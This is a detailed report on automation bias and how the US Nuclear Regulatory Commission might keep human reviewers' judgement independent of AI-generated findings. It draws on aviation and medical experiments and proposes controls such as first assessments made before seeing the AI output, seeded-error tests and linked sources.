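Professional pilots make these errors too. Adam Stein's conference paper *AI-Assisted Safety Assessment* (2026) describes pilots who had said they would not shut down an engine in response to a false automated alert, but did so in the simulator. Surveys are therefore a poor way to find out whether reviewers check AI output.

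### Signatures and second readers

The NRC's main safeguard is that a named official answers for each finding. Experiments with pilots partly tested whether this kind of accountability helps. In *Automation Bias* (1998), Mosier, Skitka and colleagues made some pilots accountable for how they used the automation, which had no significant effect on their performance. When the researchers regrouped the pilots afterwards, those who said they felt accountable had checked the automation more often and made fewer errors. But this may be because careful pilots are more likely to report feeling accountable.

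According to Stein, a later experiment by Skitka, Mosier and Burdick found that personal accountability reduced both kinds of error, while merely complying with a procedure did not give the same protection. A signature block on a safety evaluation may make a reviewer feel answerable for the findings, or it may become just another box to fill in.

Regulators also rely on second readers. Skitka tested whether a second person helped in an experiment with 144 students. Half the sessions used one person and half used two. Both members of a pair were responsible for watching the instruments, but the second also had to solve multiplication problems. On average, participants missed 1.85 of the six events that the automated monitor did not announce and followed 3.25 of its six wrong instructions. Working in pairs made no significant difference.

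If two people each independently missed 31 percent of the silent events, together they would miss only about 10 percent. In the earlier formula for two checks, the beta factor for this experiment was close to one. It should be lower at the NRC, where a branch chief and a lawyer read an evaluation for different reasons and with different experience. But if both read only the text the reviewer wrote with a tool's help, neither will see the test report the tool left out.

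Skitka also tested some simple remedies in the same experiment. Adding the word "Verify" to the monitor's messages had no effect, and neither did telling the students that they must verify every instruction. Explaining the two kinds of error to them reduced commission errors to an average of 2.59 out of six, compared with 3.84 after ordinary training, but did not reduce omission errors.

### Doctors who get wrong advice

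Most of the controlled research on advice to professionals comes from medicine, where researchers can use cases with known diagnoses. Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues tested hospital clinicians in 13 US states on nine written cases of acute respiratory failure (*Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients*, 2023). The clinicians judged whether each patient had pneumonia, heart failure or chronic obstructive pulmonary disease. The Hospitalist reports that 226 of them saw AI predictions with explanations and 231 saw the predictions alone.

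Accurate predictions raised the clinicians' accuracy by 2.9 percentage points, or 4.4 with explanations. Predictions from a deliberately biased model lowered it by 11.3 points, or 9.1 with explanations. A bad prediction thus did roughly four times as much damage as a good one did good, if the clinicians had no explanation. The share of bad predictions at which the benefit disappears is

break-even share = gain ÷ (gain + loss) = 2.9 ÷ (2.9 + 11.3) = 20%

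The break-even error rate for Skitka's students is also about 20 percent, though the match is probably a coincidence because the tasks were so different. Most tools a regulator would consider are wrong less than a fifth of the time, so they would pass a test of average accuracy. But if errors in the cases where the tool fails do ten times as much harm as ordinary errors, the break-even rate in the medical study drops to 2.5 percent.

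Experience only partly protects experts from wrong machine advice. An October 2026 review, *Augmentation or erosion?*, describes an experiment in which Dratsch and colleagues had 27 radiologists read 50 mammograms with suggested ratings that the radiologists believed came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to build trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. The most experienced readers rated 82.3 percent of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right and 45.5 percent when it was wrong. The least experienced fell from 79.7 percent to 19.8 percent. A good commercial tool would be wrong much less often, though a lower error rate might also make readers less alert.

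Language models produce the same effect. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a 2025 trial in Pakistan in which 44 physicians worked on six written cases in 75 minutes. All had completed a 20-hour AI course that included how to evaluate AI output critically. They could choose whether to consult recommendations from ChatGPT-4o. Half of the physicians had the original recommendations, and the other half had versions with deliberate errors in three of the six cases.

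The physicians with the flawed set scored 73.3 percent on diagnostic reasoning, against 84.9 percent for the others, an adjusted difference of 14 points. Those scores average all six cases, so if the three clean cases were unaffected, the physicians lost about 28 points on the flawed ones. The trial suggests that a training course is not sufficient protection, but it can't show whether the physicians would have done better without ChatGPT, because every participant had access to it.

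Experts don't always defer to machine advice. In the pathology experiment *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), specialists first estimated whether tumour cells made up more than 25 percent of a sample, then saw an AI estimate and could revise their own. They moved to the other side of the 25 percent threshold in only 67 of 560 assessments. Of these changes, 29 corrected a mistake and 38 replaced a correct answer with a wrong one. Those 38 are about 7 percent of all assessments, within the range of 6 to 11 percent that Stein reports from earlier medical studies. Unlike these pathologists, a reviewer who starts from an AI draft has not first committed to their own estimate.

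### Do explanations help?

AI tools for regulators often include explanations with their advice, as the NRC's tool for power uprates does. In the study by Jabbour and colleagues, explanations that marked parts of the medical images did not significantly reduce the harm from biased predictions. *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?* reports a similar result for 35 neurosurgeons reading brain scans. AI predictions raised their accuracy from 82.5 to 87.7 percent, and highlighting the relevant areas added less than one percentage point, which was not statistically significant.

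Written reasoning might help specialists more than highlighted pixels do, because they can find the faulty step. Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues (2026) gave 101 US radiologists 20 cases each in *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy*. One group had no AI. The others had GPT-4's diagnosis alone, its five most likely diagnoses with short reasons, or one diagnosis with step-by-step reasoning. The step-by-step version raised accuracy by 12.2 points over the group without AI. Neither of the other versions made a significant difference.

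The list of five diagnoses misled radiologists most. When GPT-4's first choice was wrong, radiologists given the list adopted it in 63 to 80 percent of cases, depending on whether the explanation was sound. With the step-by-step version, they adopted a wrong diagnosis in about 30 percent of cases. Perhaps radiologists took the list as a sign that someone had already considered the alternatives, rather than as a reason for doubt.

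Part of the benefit may have come from better advice. GPT-4 was right in 80 percent of cases when it wrote out its steps, but when it produced a list, its first choice was right in only 65 percent. When Spitzer and colleagues compared only cases where all three versions were equally right or wrong, the step-by-step version no longer had a significant advantage, although this left fewer cases. In *Performance of Large Language Models in Diagnosing Rare Hematologic Diseases*, by contrast, physicians who had received a biased answer did not recover when they saw the model's reasoning.

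An explanation is useful to a regulator if a specialist could use it to find an error. A reviewer can check a reason such as "Low priority because the change does not affect accident analysis," but a list of six similar amendments gives the reviewer more to read and no obvious place to look for the mistake.

### 400 findings, 20 of them wrong

Suppose that AI produces 400 findings during a large licence review, and that 5 percent of them are wrong. That makes 20 errors, and the number left after human review is

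errors left = findings × share wrong × (1 − share of errors caught)

If 5 percent of 400 items are wrong, reviewers who catch 80 percent of the 20 errors miss 4, and reviewers who catch 40 percent miss 12, but the signed file would look the same in both cases. The lower rate is plausible, since the students in Skitka's experiment resisted only 35 percent of the wrong instructions.

A more accurate tool does not necessarily reduce the number of errors that go uncaught. Suppose the developer cuts the share of wrong findings from 5 percent to 2 percent, so that there are eight errors instead of 20. If the reviewers then relax and catch 40 percent of errors instead of 80 percent, 4.8 errors remain, compared with four before. To make up for the weaker checking, the tool would have to be wrong less than 1.7 percent of the time. Reviewers are likely to relax somewhat, because someone who checks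 everything now finds an error once in 50 findings instead of once in 20, and the other 49 checks feel like wasted effort.

Current models make fewer mistakes than GPT-4 and GPT-4o did in these trials, which raises the average benefit but gives users fewer reminders to check the output. The formula excludes problems the tool missed, because they are not among the 400 findings.

### Months instead of minutes

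A pilot may have seconds to respond to an alert, while a licensing reviewer has months. Stein, who directs nuclear energy innovation at the Breakthrough Institute, a US research group that supports nuclear power, wrote a paper on how this difference affects automation bias. He sees advantages in slow review. Reviewers have time to think, several people read the result, and having to justify a finding in writing forces reviewers to engage with the evidence, unless the tool writes the justification.

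But Stein names four risks particular to slow review. One is habituation, in which reviewers who have used a reliable tool for months or years may begin to treat the absence of a warning as evidence that there is no problem. This is plausible, but the experiments above were too short to confirm it. Skitka's students spent little more than an hour on their eight flights, and the physicians in Pakistan had 75 minutes. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) notes that people's early experience with a system strongly shapes how they use it later. If so, NRC staff may be forming lasting habits during the present pilots.

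Another risk is cognitive offloading, or letting the tool read documents that are too long and dense to take in. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, a review of AI in medical education, offers some support for this concern. It reports that people defer to an algorithm more as its output becomes harder to check. Nuclear applications are an extreme case. A reviewer can check a cited failure rate in two minutes, but checking the statement "the application identifies no other shared failure modes" could mean reading several hundred pages.

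The evidence on skill loss comes from aviation. Stephen Casner's team gave 16 pilots simple instrument failures in a simulator, such as a faulty airspeed reading. Casner told Inside Science that the pilots were good at noticing that something was wrong but less good at working out what. The team recommended more practice. A regulator that uses AI for first checks could similarly end up with staff who sense that an analysis is odd but no longer know how to find the problem. At the NRC, the loss of experienced staff would make this worse.

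Stein's fourth risk is diffused responsibility, where each person assumes that someone else has checked the AI output. He relies on the finding that teams did no better than individuals, which comes from students working side by side for a single session. His other example, which is closer to an institutional setting, is from the 2003 invasion of Iraq, when operators of the American Patriot missile system shot down a British Tornado and a US Navy F/A-18, killing three people. A later analysis attributed the shootdowns to unwarranted trust in the system's identification of targets and to training that put too little emphasis on checking it independently. But the operators had only seconds to decide, so the case is better evidence about training and culture than about slow review.

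Stein acknowledges that direct evidence on AI-assisted nuclear review is limited because the practice is so new, and he cites no experiment on nuclear reviewers. His paper is best read as a forecast based on other professions. The forecast is useful in practice because it shifts attention from how often the tool is wrong to the question "When the AI makes an error, will anyone catch it?" The next section covers his recommended controls, such as having reviewers form a first assessment before they see the AI's.

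Deadlines reduce one advantage of slow review. In the pathology experiment, time pressure left the rate of harmful switches at about 7 percent but made the resulting mistakes larger. Reviewers working to the 18-month limit under Executive Order 14300 have much more time than those pathologists did, though perhaps not when they have several hundred pages to review.

### What people miss without AI

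Human reviewers also miss things, as the boron problem in NuScale's design showed, though critics of AI tools sometimes compare the tools with a reviewer who misses nothing. Skitka's students who worked without the monitor mishandled 16 of the 88 events on which it was right, while those who had it mishandled five.

Help from a language model often improves experts' average performance. Goh and colleagues, in *GPT-4 assistance for improvement of physician performance on patient care tasks* (2025), randomly assigned 92 physicians to use GPT-4 plus their usual resources, or the usual resources alone. According to NEJM Journal Watch, the 67 attending physicians and 25 residents worked on five complex cases based on real patients. The tasks required them to weigh treatments, tests and risks rather than make a diagnosis, so this trial resembles licensing work more than most of the others do. The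 group with GPT-4 did significantly better but took longer over each case. The hospital's account, Mitchell's *Better Together* (2025), adds that the group's decisions were safer.

In another trial that Stein cites, physicians' accuracy on chest pain cases rose with GPT-4 from 47 to 65 percent for one group of patients and from 63 to 80 percent for another. The NRC wants AI to both improve and shorten reviews. Physicians in the Goh trial improved but spent more time, so their result doesn't support both aims together.

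People can also lose the benefit of good advice by rejecting it. *Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI* describes a 2024 trial with 50 physicians. The median score for diagnostic reasoning was 76 percent with access to GPT-4 and 74 percent without it, a difference that could easily be chance. Yet GPT-4 alone scored 16 points higher than the unaided physicians. *AI Consilium* (2026), which summarises this research, describes a 2026 trial in which AI improved diagnosis whether physicians consulted it before or after forming their own opinion. But physicians with AI did not clearly outperform the AI alone in either that trial or the 2025 one.

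The same can happen with the 400 findings, of which 380 are correct. If reviewers wrongly change one in 100 of those 380, they add 3.8 errors, about as many as the four that get past a careful reviewer. A manager who praised staff for disagreeing with the tool might therefore make the evaluations worse. Wrongly doubting a sound finding is the easier mistake to correct, though, because the company's answer to a request for additional information should settle the matter, whereas nothing prompts anyone to return to an unsound finding that the reviewer accepted.

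It is also uncertain how strong automation bias is among professionals at work. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) counted nine studies that found the bias and four that did not. In five of the nine, paid online workers did tasks in which they had no stake or knowledge, such as predicting whether a criminal would reoffend. The bias was much weaker in studies where experts did tasks from their own work, and these included all four studies that found no bias. Thirteen studies are not many, and the radiologists in the mammogram experiment showed the bias even though they were experts doing a familiar task. Still, an NRC reviewer has more reason to be careful than an online worker with no stake in the answer.

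### A comparison for the NRC

Much of the disagreement between these studies comes from their different baselines. The Pakistani trial compared physicians who got flawed advice with physicians who got good advice, so it could show harm from AI but not benefit. The 2025 Goh trial compared physicians with and without GPT-4 but did not plant errors, so it reveals little about the effects of bad advice. Jabbour and colleagues included an unaided baseline and two kinds of advice, and their design is the best one for a regulator to copy.

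The NRC would need to give aided and unaided reviewers the same applications and the same number of hours, then count the safety problems each group missed. Engineers could insert realistic flaws into old applications, including some of a kind that the tool tends to flag and some that it tends to overlook. Well-known problems, such as the boron problem in NuScale's design, would be unsuitable because the model may have learned about them in training. Testing the tool alone on the same applications would show whether the reviewers' changes improved its output.

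Serious flaws should count for more than minor ones. In a simple average, the aided reviewers would score higher if they found more flaws in total, even if they found fewer of the serious ones. The NRC would also have to repeat the test with the same staff after a year or so of daily use, because Stein's argument is about what happens then. If the aided group did well in both rounds, that would be strong evidence against his argument.

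Such a trial is practical but would detect only large effects. With 20 reviewers in each group and five serious flaws for each reviewer to find, each group has 100 chances to find a flaw. If the unaided group found 60 and the aided group 45, the difference would be just large enough that chance would be an unlikely explanation. A result of 60 against 50 could plausibly be due to chance. At 40 hours per reviewer, one round would take 1,600 hours, slightly more than the NRC estimated for the Callaway amendment and its exemptions.

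## Working methods that keep a reviewer's judgement independent

Designers of nuclear control rooms decide which jobs to give to machines and which to keep for people, and they have to make sure that people will notice when a machine gets something wrong. NRC staff judge those decisions using a guide called NUREG-0711. The NRC now has the same problem in its own offices, and Stein proposes that it apply the same discipline to its own use of AI. He also recommends a set of working methods, which he has not tested.

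### NUREG-0711, applied to the regulator

Part of NUREG-0711, whose third revision dates from 2012, deals with function allocation, the assignment of each job in a plant to people, to machines or to both. The NRC distinguishes five levels of automation:

1. Manual control, in which a person does the whole job.
2. Shared operation, in which the machine does some parts and a person does the others.
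3. Operation by consent, in which the machine takes over when a person tells it to, under close supervision.
4. Operation by exception, in which the machine runs alone except in situations, defined in advance, that call for a person.
5. Fully automatic operation.

A company designing a plant has to choose a level of automation for each function and give its reasons. Good reasons to automate include the need for a response within a few seconds, constant repetition and the need for very precise control. Jobs that take knowledge and judgement should go to people. People may also keep jobs that a machine could do, so that they know what is going on if they have to take over, or so that they don't get bored.

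Designers must also count the work that automation creates. Someone has to monitor the machine, detect its failures and take manual control when needed, and one person's combined tasks must be manageable, not just each task alone. A licensing branch would therefore have to add up the time its checks take. At five minutes for each of the 400 AI findings in the earlier example, the checks take about 33 hours, and reviewers can't complete them if a manager has already cut those hours from the schedule. To take manual control, a reviewer would still need to be able to search ADAMS by hand when SimplifAI gives a strange answer.

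According to the guide's criteria for plant modifications, a period of change can make different demands on people than either the old arrangement or the new one. NRC staff are in such a period now, with pilots under way and a reorganisation less than six months old.

The NRC's 2023 *Artificial Intelligence Strategic Plan* uses a different scale, from no AI to full autonomy. At level 2, a person vets the machine's recommendations and carries them out, while at level 3 the machine decides under human supervision. Higher levels may need more regulatory scrutiny. The NRC wrote the scale for nuclear plants, and the plan's appendix on the agency's own use of AI assigns no levels.

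An AI tool's autonomy would be a poor guide to how carefully to check its office work. A program that checks page numbers overnight is highly autonomous but almost harmless, while a chatbot that suggests a value for a safety limit has very little autonomy, yet a wrong value could end up in a licence.

### Three tasks, graded by consequence

Checks should therefore depend on what happens if an error gets through. For three common tasks, NUREG-0711's levels might apply like this:

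| Task | Level of automation | What the reviewer does |
|---|---|---|
| Checking an application's format | Operation by exception | Looks at what the tool flags, plus a small sample of what it passes |
| Summarising past precedents | Shared operation | Opens every cited page and runs a separate search |
| Deciding whether a plant meets a safety limit | Manual control, with AI output afterwards | Writes a first assessment, compares it with the tool's and signs with reasons; a second specialist checks |

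A formatting error takes only an email to fix. The main precaution is to let the tool flag problems but not correct them, because a program that tidies "less than" signs or converts units can change a limit while appearing to change only the layout.

Checking the precedent summary takes judgement as well as verification. *Distinguishing Verification from Judgment in Human-in-the-Loop Evidence Synthesis* (2026), a conference paper from health research, separates checking an output against a target from deciding what counts as a better answer. A reviewer who confirms that a cited page mentions containment pressure is checking against a target. Whether an approval for eight hours is similar enough to a request for 30 hours is a judgement, and adding a human reviewer doesn't settle it unless someone has made the rule explicit. Before the search, a branch could write down which features make a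 case comparable, such as the pump type and the manufacturer's test conditions, so that the tool's selection doesn't become the rule by default.

The decision on the safety limit requires both verification and judgement. In the earlier valve example, a reviewer can verify that the accident analysis allows twelve seconds, but must judge whether a valve that takes eleven has enough margin. According to Nuclear News, the Energy Department's drafting test found problems with this distinction between limits and operating ranges, so a specialist should do the verification too.

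The NRC has a precedent for this kind of grading in power uprates. According to the NEI summary of the December 2025 meetings, it has drafted an appendix to its guide on graded reviews that matches staff resources to each submittal by risk. But that approach grades the application, and a section's importance is an imperfect guide to the importance of an AI-written sentence in it. An AI-written sentence in a low-priority section can still get something important wrong, such as a pump limit.

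In Nakanishi's pilot, the project manager's tool proposes the bin for each section. If the same bins determined which AI conclusions get an independent check, the tool's proposals could exempt its own mistakes from that check. A person should assign the bins, or at least pick a few sections at random from the lowest bin and review them fully.

### A first assessment before the AI output

For the valve, the reviewer reads the test records and the accident analysis, then writes down a provisional answer, the main reason for it and the weakest point in the company's case. After saving that note, the reviewer opens the AI output and explains any change of mind in a sentence or two. The method mainly guards against anchoring and following wrong advice. It also helps with omissions, since the reviewer has a separate list of weak points to compare with the tool's.

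The evidence for having reviewers make their own judgement before seeing the AI's is encouraging but limited. The pathologists in the previous section, who estimated first, seldom crossed the decision threshold afterwards, though slightly more of their changes did harm than good. In the 2026 trial, physicians benefited from AI whether they consulted it before or after making their own assessment, which suggests that a reviewer loses little by consulting it afterwards.

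The sample prompt in Nakanishi's slides produces a one-page summary of the application, including the rationale for the changes and their effect on the plant. If that page circulates at the kickoff meeting, every specialist will have read an AI account of the case before opening the evidence. The project manager could limit the page to facts such as the plant type, the list of changes and the requested date. Even then, the company's own argument will anchor the reviewer, as it always has.

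The obvious objection is that all this gives back the time that AI saved. Applied to everything, it would. Suppose that an uprate review has 120 technical areas, that each takes 40 hours without AI and 24 with it, and that comparing a full first assessment with the AI output adds four hours:

| Arrangement | Hours | Saved |
|---|---|---|
| No AI | 4,800 | – |
| AI first in all areas | 2,880 | 1,920 |
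| Full first assessment in all areas | 5,280 | −480 |
| Full first assessment in 12 areas, AI first in the rest | 3,120 | 1,680 |

If the agency requires first assessments in a tenth of the areas, it keeps 88 percent of the saving. That figure is a little optimistic, because the areas that matter most for safety tend to take longest. If those 12 areas each took three times as long as the others, the agency would keep 69 percent. Stein likewise wants the method only for safety-significant findings, where an undetected error would justify the extra effort. The objection therefore holds against requiring first assessments everywhere, but is weak against requiring them only in the areas that matter most for safety.

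Under a tight deadline, a reviewer can reduce the first assessment to "no concerns", typed two minutes before opening the AI draft. Requiring a number or a named weak point makes this harder, as does having a branch chief read a few of the notes, which takes perhaps an hour a month.

### Links that reach the evidence

Links from each finding to its source help reviewers catch invented citations and altered conditions, as the containment pressure example showed. Stein wants each finding linked to the document and specific claim behind it, and also to the requirement it addresses. A reviewer can then check whether the cited fact, even if true, is relevant to that requirement.

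Linking each AI finding to its sources also helps staff correct errors across many cases. If the NRC discovered that a 2011 safety evaluation had misreported a pump test, staff could list all the findings that relied on that evaluation and reopen them. Without the links, they could correct the one case in which someone noticed the mistake but would have no quick way to find the others. Links can therefore help address the kind of repeated error that made Robodebt so hard to stop.

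Most of the work falls on whoever builds the tool, though reviewers need time to open the links. The method becomes a formality when a link leads to the front page of a 300-page report, or when nobody clicks. Software can record whether a reviewer opened a source, but not whether the reviewer understood it, and requiring a recorded visit for every link would lead reviewers to open many sources only briefly.

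### How far from the limit?

"The change meets the guideline" is true of the valve in the first section, whose annual testing would add 3 in a million to the plant's core damage frequency. It is also an unhelpful way to put it. A better output would state how much could go wrong before the answer changed:

margin factor = guideline limit ÷ estimate = 10 in a million ÷ 3 in a million = 3.3

The estimate rises in proportion to the valve's fault rate, so the request would reach the limit if the valve developed a fault every 7.5 years instead of every 25. The reviewer then needs to know how much data supports the figure of 25 years. One fault in 25 years of valve operation gives that rate, and so do four faults in 100 years. With one fault, the 95 percent confidence interval extends to a fault every 4.5 years, well past the limit. With four, it extends only to about one every ten years. Both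 records produce the same estimate and margin factor, but only the larger one gives the reviewer much confidence that the request is within the limit.

A calculated interval of this kind differs from a language model's statement that it has "high confidence". The model generates those words like any others, and they are informative only if staff have checked the model's past statements of confidence against what turned out to be right. Stein suggests that reviewers learn where a tool tends to fail, as they learn the limits of a safety-analysis code.

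Reminders to verify made no difference to the students in Skitka's study, and reviewers soon stop noticing a caveat attached to every finding. Having the tool withhold its conclusion when the interval crosses the limit, and show the reviewer the inputs instead, would be more effective. This would slow the review somewhat, but in the cases where speed is least useful.

### Practice without the tool

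Reviewers should do some reviews, or parts of reviews, without AI to preserve the skills they need to recognise a bad answer, such as searching for "containment overpressure" by hand. The evidence for this is an analogy from aviation, where researchers recommended practice because pilots had trouble diagnosing simple instrument failures. How often a licensing engineer would need such practice is unknown.

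If a tenth of the work is done without AI, the agency gives up a tenth of the time AI would have saved. If those reviews are chosen at random, they can also serve as a comparison group for the AI-assisted ones. A less visible expense is maintaining the old search tools, data and written procedures that staff need to work without AI. The agency may be tempted to cut these once most people have stopped using them.

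A manager with a deadline will want to use the easiest amendment for the exercise. Staff will then pass every time because nothing could go wrong in the case they practised on.

### Reasons and disagreements on file

The reviewer who signs a finding should state what they checked and what they didn't: "I compared the twelve-second limit with the accident analysis. I relied on the tool for the list of earlier approvals." This is meant to stop each person from assuming that someone else did the checking. Experiments support this only if people feel answerable, which a signature alone doesn't guarantee.

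Those two sentences take a reviewer a minute to write, but an AI assistant can write them in a second, and the control would fail if the reviewer let it. A branch chief could check by picking one finding and asking the reviewer to explain it without looking at the screen. Most engineers would find that a normal conversation, provided every reviewer is asked.

Reviewers should also note where they departed from the AI output and why, including any doubts they couldn't resolve. Stein worries that staff who challenge a tool may miss deadlines or damage their reputations, so that formal permission to disagree means little. Written notes make disagreement ordinary, and the people who maintain the tool can use them to see what to fix. The NRC's Buggs told FedScoop that his team adjusts SimplifAI in response to user feedback, but users report only the errors they notice. The notes have the same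 limit, because they won't record a problem that both the reviewer and the tool missed.

Requiring each reviewer to disagree with the tool in a set share of cases, such as 5 percent, would ruin this record, because reviewers would meet the quota with trivial wording changes. Stein recommends that independent audits check whether the notes have substance.

### Seeded-error tests

Unlike the methods above, a seeded-error test measures how many errors the agency's reviewers catch. Someone outside the review plants known errors in AI output and counts how many the reviewers find. Airport security software similarly adds images of fake weapons to X-rays of real bags. Stein lists such tests among the ways to monitor reviewers' behaviour. He also cites evidence that pilots benefit more from training with deliberate automation failures than from warnings, so seeded-error tests may improve vigilance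 as well as measure it.

Small tests prove less than people expect. Suppose reviewers catch all of 30 planted errors. If they really missed one error in ten, the chance of such a perfect result would be 0.9³⁰, or about 4 percent. By the usual 5 percent standard, that is just unlikely enough to rule out. In general, after *n* errors without a miss,

highest plausible miss rate = 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*) ≈ 3 ÷ *n*

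For 30 errors, this gives 9.5 percent. To show that reviewers miss fewer than one in 100, the agency would need them to catch all of about 300 errors.

Comparing two groups takes more errors still. An agency might want to know whether reviewers who catch 80 percent in their first month with a tool have slipped to 60 percent after a year. For a test with an 80 percent chance of detecting such a change, at the same 5 percent standard,

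errors per group ≈ 7.85 × [*p*₁(1 − *p*₁) + *p*₂(1 − *p*₂)] ÷ (*p*₁ − *p*₂)²

where *p*₁ and *p*₂ are the two catch rates. Here that is 7.85 × (0.16 + 0.24) ÷ 0.04, or about 80 errors in each group. A slip from 80 to 70 percent would take about 290, so a gradual decline could go on for some time before a test of ordinary size revealed it.

The formula also assumes that each error is a separate trial. Twenty errors given to one careful person tell you a good deal about that person and less about the branch. Statisticians correct for this by dividing the number of errors by

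1 + (errors per reviewer − 1) × ρ

where ρ measures how alike one reviewer's results are. If ρ is 0.1, 80 errors spread over four reviewers are worth only about 28 separate ones. An uprate review involves 17 technical branches, and five errors for one reviewer in each would make 85 errors, worth about 61. The NRC would do better to plant a few errors in many places, and could reach a useful total after two or three uprates.

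Planted errors have to resemble real ones. Invented citations are easy to plant and easy to catch, so every reviewer does well on them. A fair test would include a safety limit presented as an operating range, an approval without its condition, and a relevant precedent deleted from the search results. Planted errors should also be about as rare as real ones. Reviewers who know that one finding in 10 is a plant will check harder than they do when one in 50 is wrong, so the test would overstate their normal performance.

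Planted errors are dangerous if they remain in an application after the review. The safest course is to plant them in copies of applications, although staff will then know they are in an exercise. In a live review, software would have to track every planted error and block the final signature until all of them had been removed. Each error also takes time for an engineer to devise and a reviewer to investigate. If managers use the scores to rank individuals, colleagues will soon warn each other what to look for.

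### What a 98 percent acceptance rate means

The easiest thing to track is how often reviewers accept or change AI output, since the software can count this automatically. Stein suggests that a falling rate of changes may be an early sign of automation bias. However, it may just mean that the tool has improved.

The reply is correct, and a little arithmetic shows why nobody can settle it from the acceptance rate. If reviewers change only what is wrong,

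share changed = share wrong × share of errors caught

Suppose two offices each review 400 AI findings and change eight of them. In the first office, eight findings (2 percent) were wrong, and the reviewers caught them all. In the second, 20 findings (5 percent) were wrong, and the reviewers caught eight. Both offices report 98 percent acceptance, but the second office's file still contains 12 errors.

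A seeded-error test measures the share of planted errors that reviewers catch, which an acceptance rate can't show. Suppose reviewers accept 98 percent of the tool's findings. If they also catch 85 percent of planted errors, the tool is probably good and a manager can leave them alone, but if they catch only 40 percent, they have stopped checking. Acceptance rates are still easy to track and help the agency decide when to run a test. They shouldn't become a target in either direction, since reviewers can lower the rate by rewording sentences and raise it by clicking "accept".

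### A second AI as the checker

A second AI system could do the checking, since it could read all 400 findings in minutes without getting bored. Developers are already trying this. The Department of Energy plans to add a reviewing agent to its drafting tool, and a vendor described a working design at the NRC's workshop in September 2025.

The vendor, Nuclearn, says plants use its software at more than 65 reactors. In *Automating 50.59s with AI*, Fox applied it to the rule that lets companies make some plant changes without NRC approval. A company first determines whether the rule applies, then screens the change, and does a full evaluation only if the screening calls for one. Fox estimates roughly 100 determinations and ten screenings for each evaluation.

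When Fox asked Claude Opus 4.1, then a leading model, to screen a missed turbine valve test, it produced four screening questions. The industry's guide has two, and the model had mixed in criteria from another stage. The answer looked quite professional. Newer models would probably get the questions right, but a reader who didn't know the guide would have accepted the mistake.

Nuclearn split the work into narrow tasks. The applicability step alone takes more than 20 stages and 80 calls to a language model. Separate agents look up the plant's technical specifications, search its safety report and assess technical adequacy, and another agent challenges the analysis for oversights. Fox considers the determinations and screenings ready for use. In his sales presentation, he answers "Maybe" to whether a full evaluation has satisfactory technical rigour and "Definitely" to whether it helps speed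 up an engineer's research. The slides don't include how many errors the challenging agent catches, which a regulator would need to know before relying on such an agent.

An AI checker with a good catch rate could still add little if it mostly finds errors that the human reviewer also catches. Suppose there are 20 errors among the 400 findings. The reviewer catches 12, and the checker, tested separately, catches 14. If the two work independently, the checker should find about 70 percent of the eight errors that the reviewer missed, leaving two or three. But if its 14 include all 12 that the reviewer found, six remain. An agency can measure how many of the reviewer's missed errors the checker catches by giving both the same seeded errors. A checker that shares a model and a document collection with the drafting tool is likely to miss the tool's errors, just as two valves with the same bad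 grease are likely to fail together.

The argument that an AI checker saves time is stronger. If the checker also raised false alarms on 5 percent of the 380 correct findings, it would flag 33 items in all. At five minutes each, a reviewer could go through them in under three hours, compared with 33 hours for the full set, but six errors would remain among the 367 findings that nobody read. For formatting, the time saved is well worth that risk, and for precedent summaries an AI checker is a useful addition to the reviewer's own search. For a safety limit, it would be a poor substitute for a specialist's first assessment, because reviewers would be prone to miss problems the checker didn't flag, just as they are with the original tool.

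### What regulators have adopted

The NRC is known to use the lighter controls. Nakanishi's team selects documents, vets prompts and has the tool show the criterion behind each bin it proposes. The agency also meets monthly to assess its pilots. FedScoop reported in March 2026 that NRC officials compared using AI to needing a designated driver after a night out. The comparison is apt as long as the human reviewer doesn't defer to the tool, which the experiments on automation bias suggest is difficult even for experts.

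The NRC's public accounts of its tools do not mention the more demanding methods, such as blind first assessments, scheduled reviews without AI, seeded-error tests or tracking of acceptance rates, though individual branches may be trying some of them. In 2025 the NRC planned to write rules of behaviour for staff who use generative AI. Its web page of November 2026 lists a steering committee, a workshop and the 2025 strategy as accomplishments, but not the rules.

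In the most relevant international work, the NRC, France's nuclear safety authority ASNR and the German reactor safety organisation GRS are jointly developing a framework for using and evaluating language-processing tools in oversight, with a case study from each country. The NRC's contribution concerns event reports, and the agency says that expert judgement will stay "firmly in the loop". The framework would suit a shared seeded-error test, since three sets of reviewers would reach a useful sample sooner than one.

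The NRC's choice of measures will shape which of these methods stay in use during a busy year. Flanders' 2025 plan promised indicators under seven headings, including productivity, adoption and public confidence, but none concerns how well reviewers catch errors. Caroline Carusone, who succeeded Flanders as chief AI officer in June 2026, wants to hear that inspectors spend less time on administration and that reviewers find information faster. She added that this must not compromise "the quality or independence of our regulatory decisions", Wilkinson reported. The agency can measure time savings from timesheets but has no comparable figure for independence. The rate at which reviewers catch deliberately seeded errors would be a reasonable start.

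## Rules on who answers for a regulator's use of AI

No US rule requires the NRC to measure how many errors its reviewers catch. The closest is a White House memorandum, M-25-21, which requires federal agencies to test high-impact AI tools, train the people who operate them and have an official sign to accept the risk. All of the NRC's AI tools formally give advice, so these duties could cover them only if advice can count as high-impact.

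*Accelerating Federal Use of AI through Innovation, Governance, and Public Trust* (Vought, 2025) urges federal agencies to adopt AI quickly and drop needless restrictions, while setting minimum safeguards for the uses that could do most harm. Vought issued the memorandum as director of the Office of Management and Budget (OMB), which supervises the management of federal agencies. The memorandum applies to independent regulators, including the NRC, but governs only an agency's own use of AI, not a power company's. It creates no rights for the public, so if the NRC ignored it, OMB could object, but a plant's neighbours couldn't sue on the basis of the memorandum alone.

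### What makes AI high-impact

AI is high-impact when its output "serves as a principal basis" for decisions or actions with a legal, material, binding or significant effect on any of six areas. The two that matter most for a nuclear regulator are human health and safety, and critical infrastructure or public safety. The others include civil rights and classified information.

The memorandum defines AI broadly. Even the simplest systems can qualify, so it would cover Homiack's word-counting classifier for event reports as well as a language model. But it excludes systems that only follow rules written by people. It would therefore not have required these safeguards for Robodebt, a well-known failure of automated government, which used such a system to average incomes.

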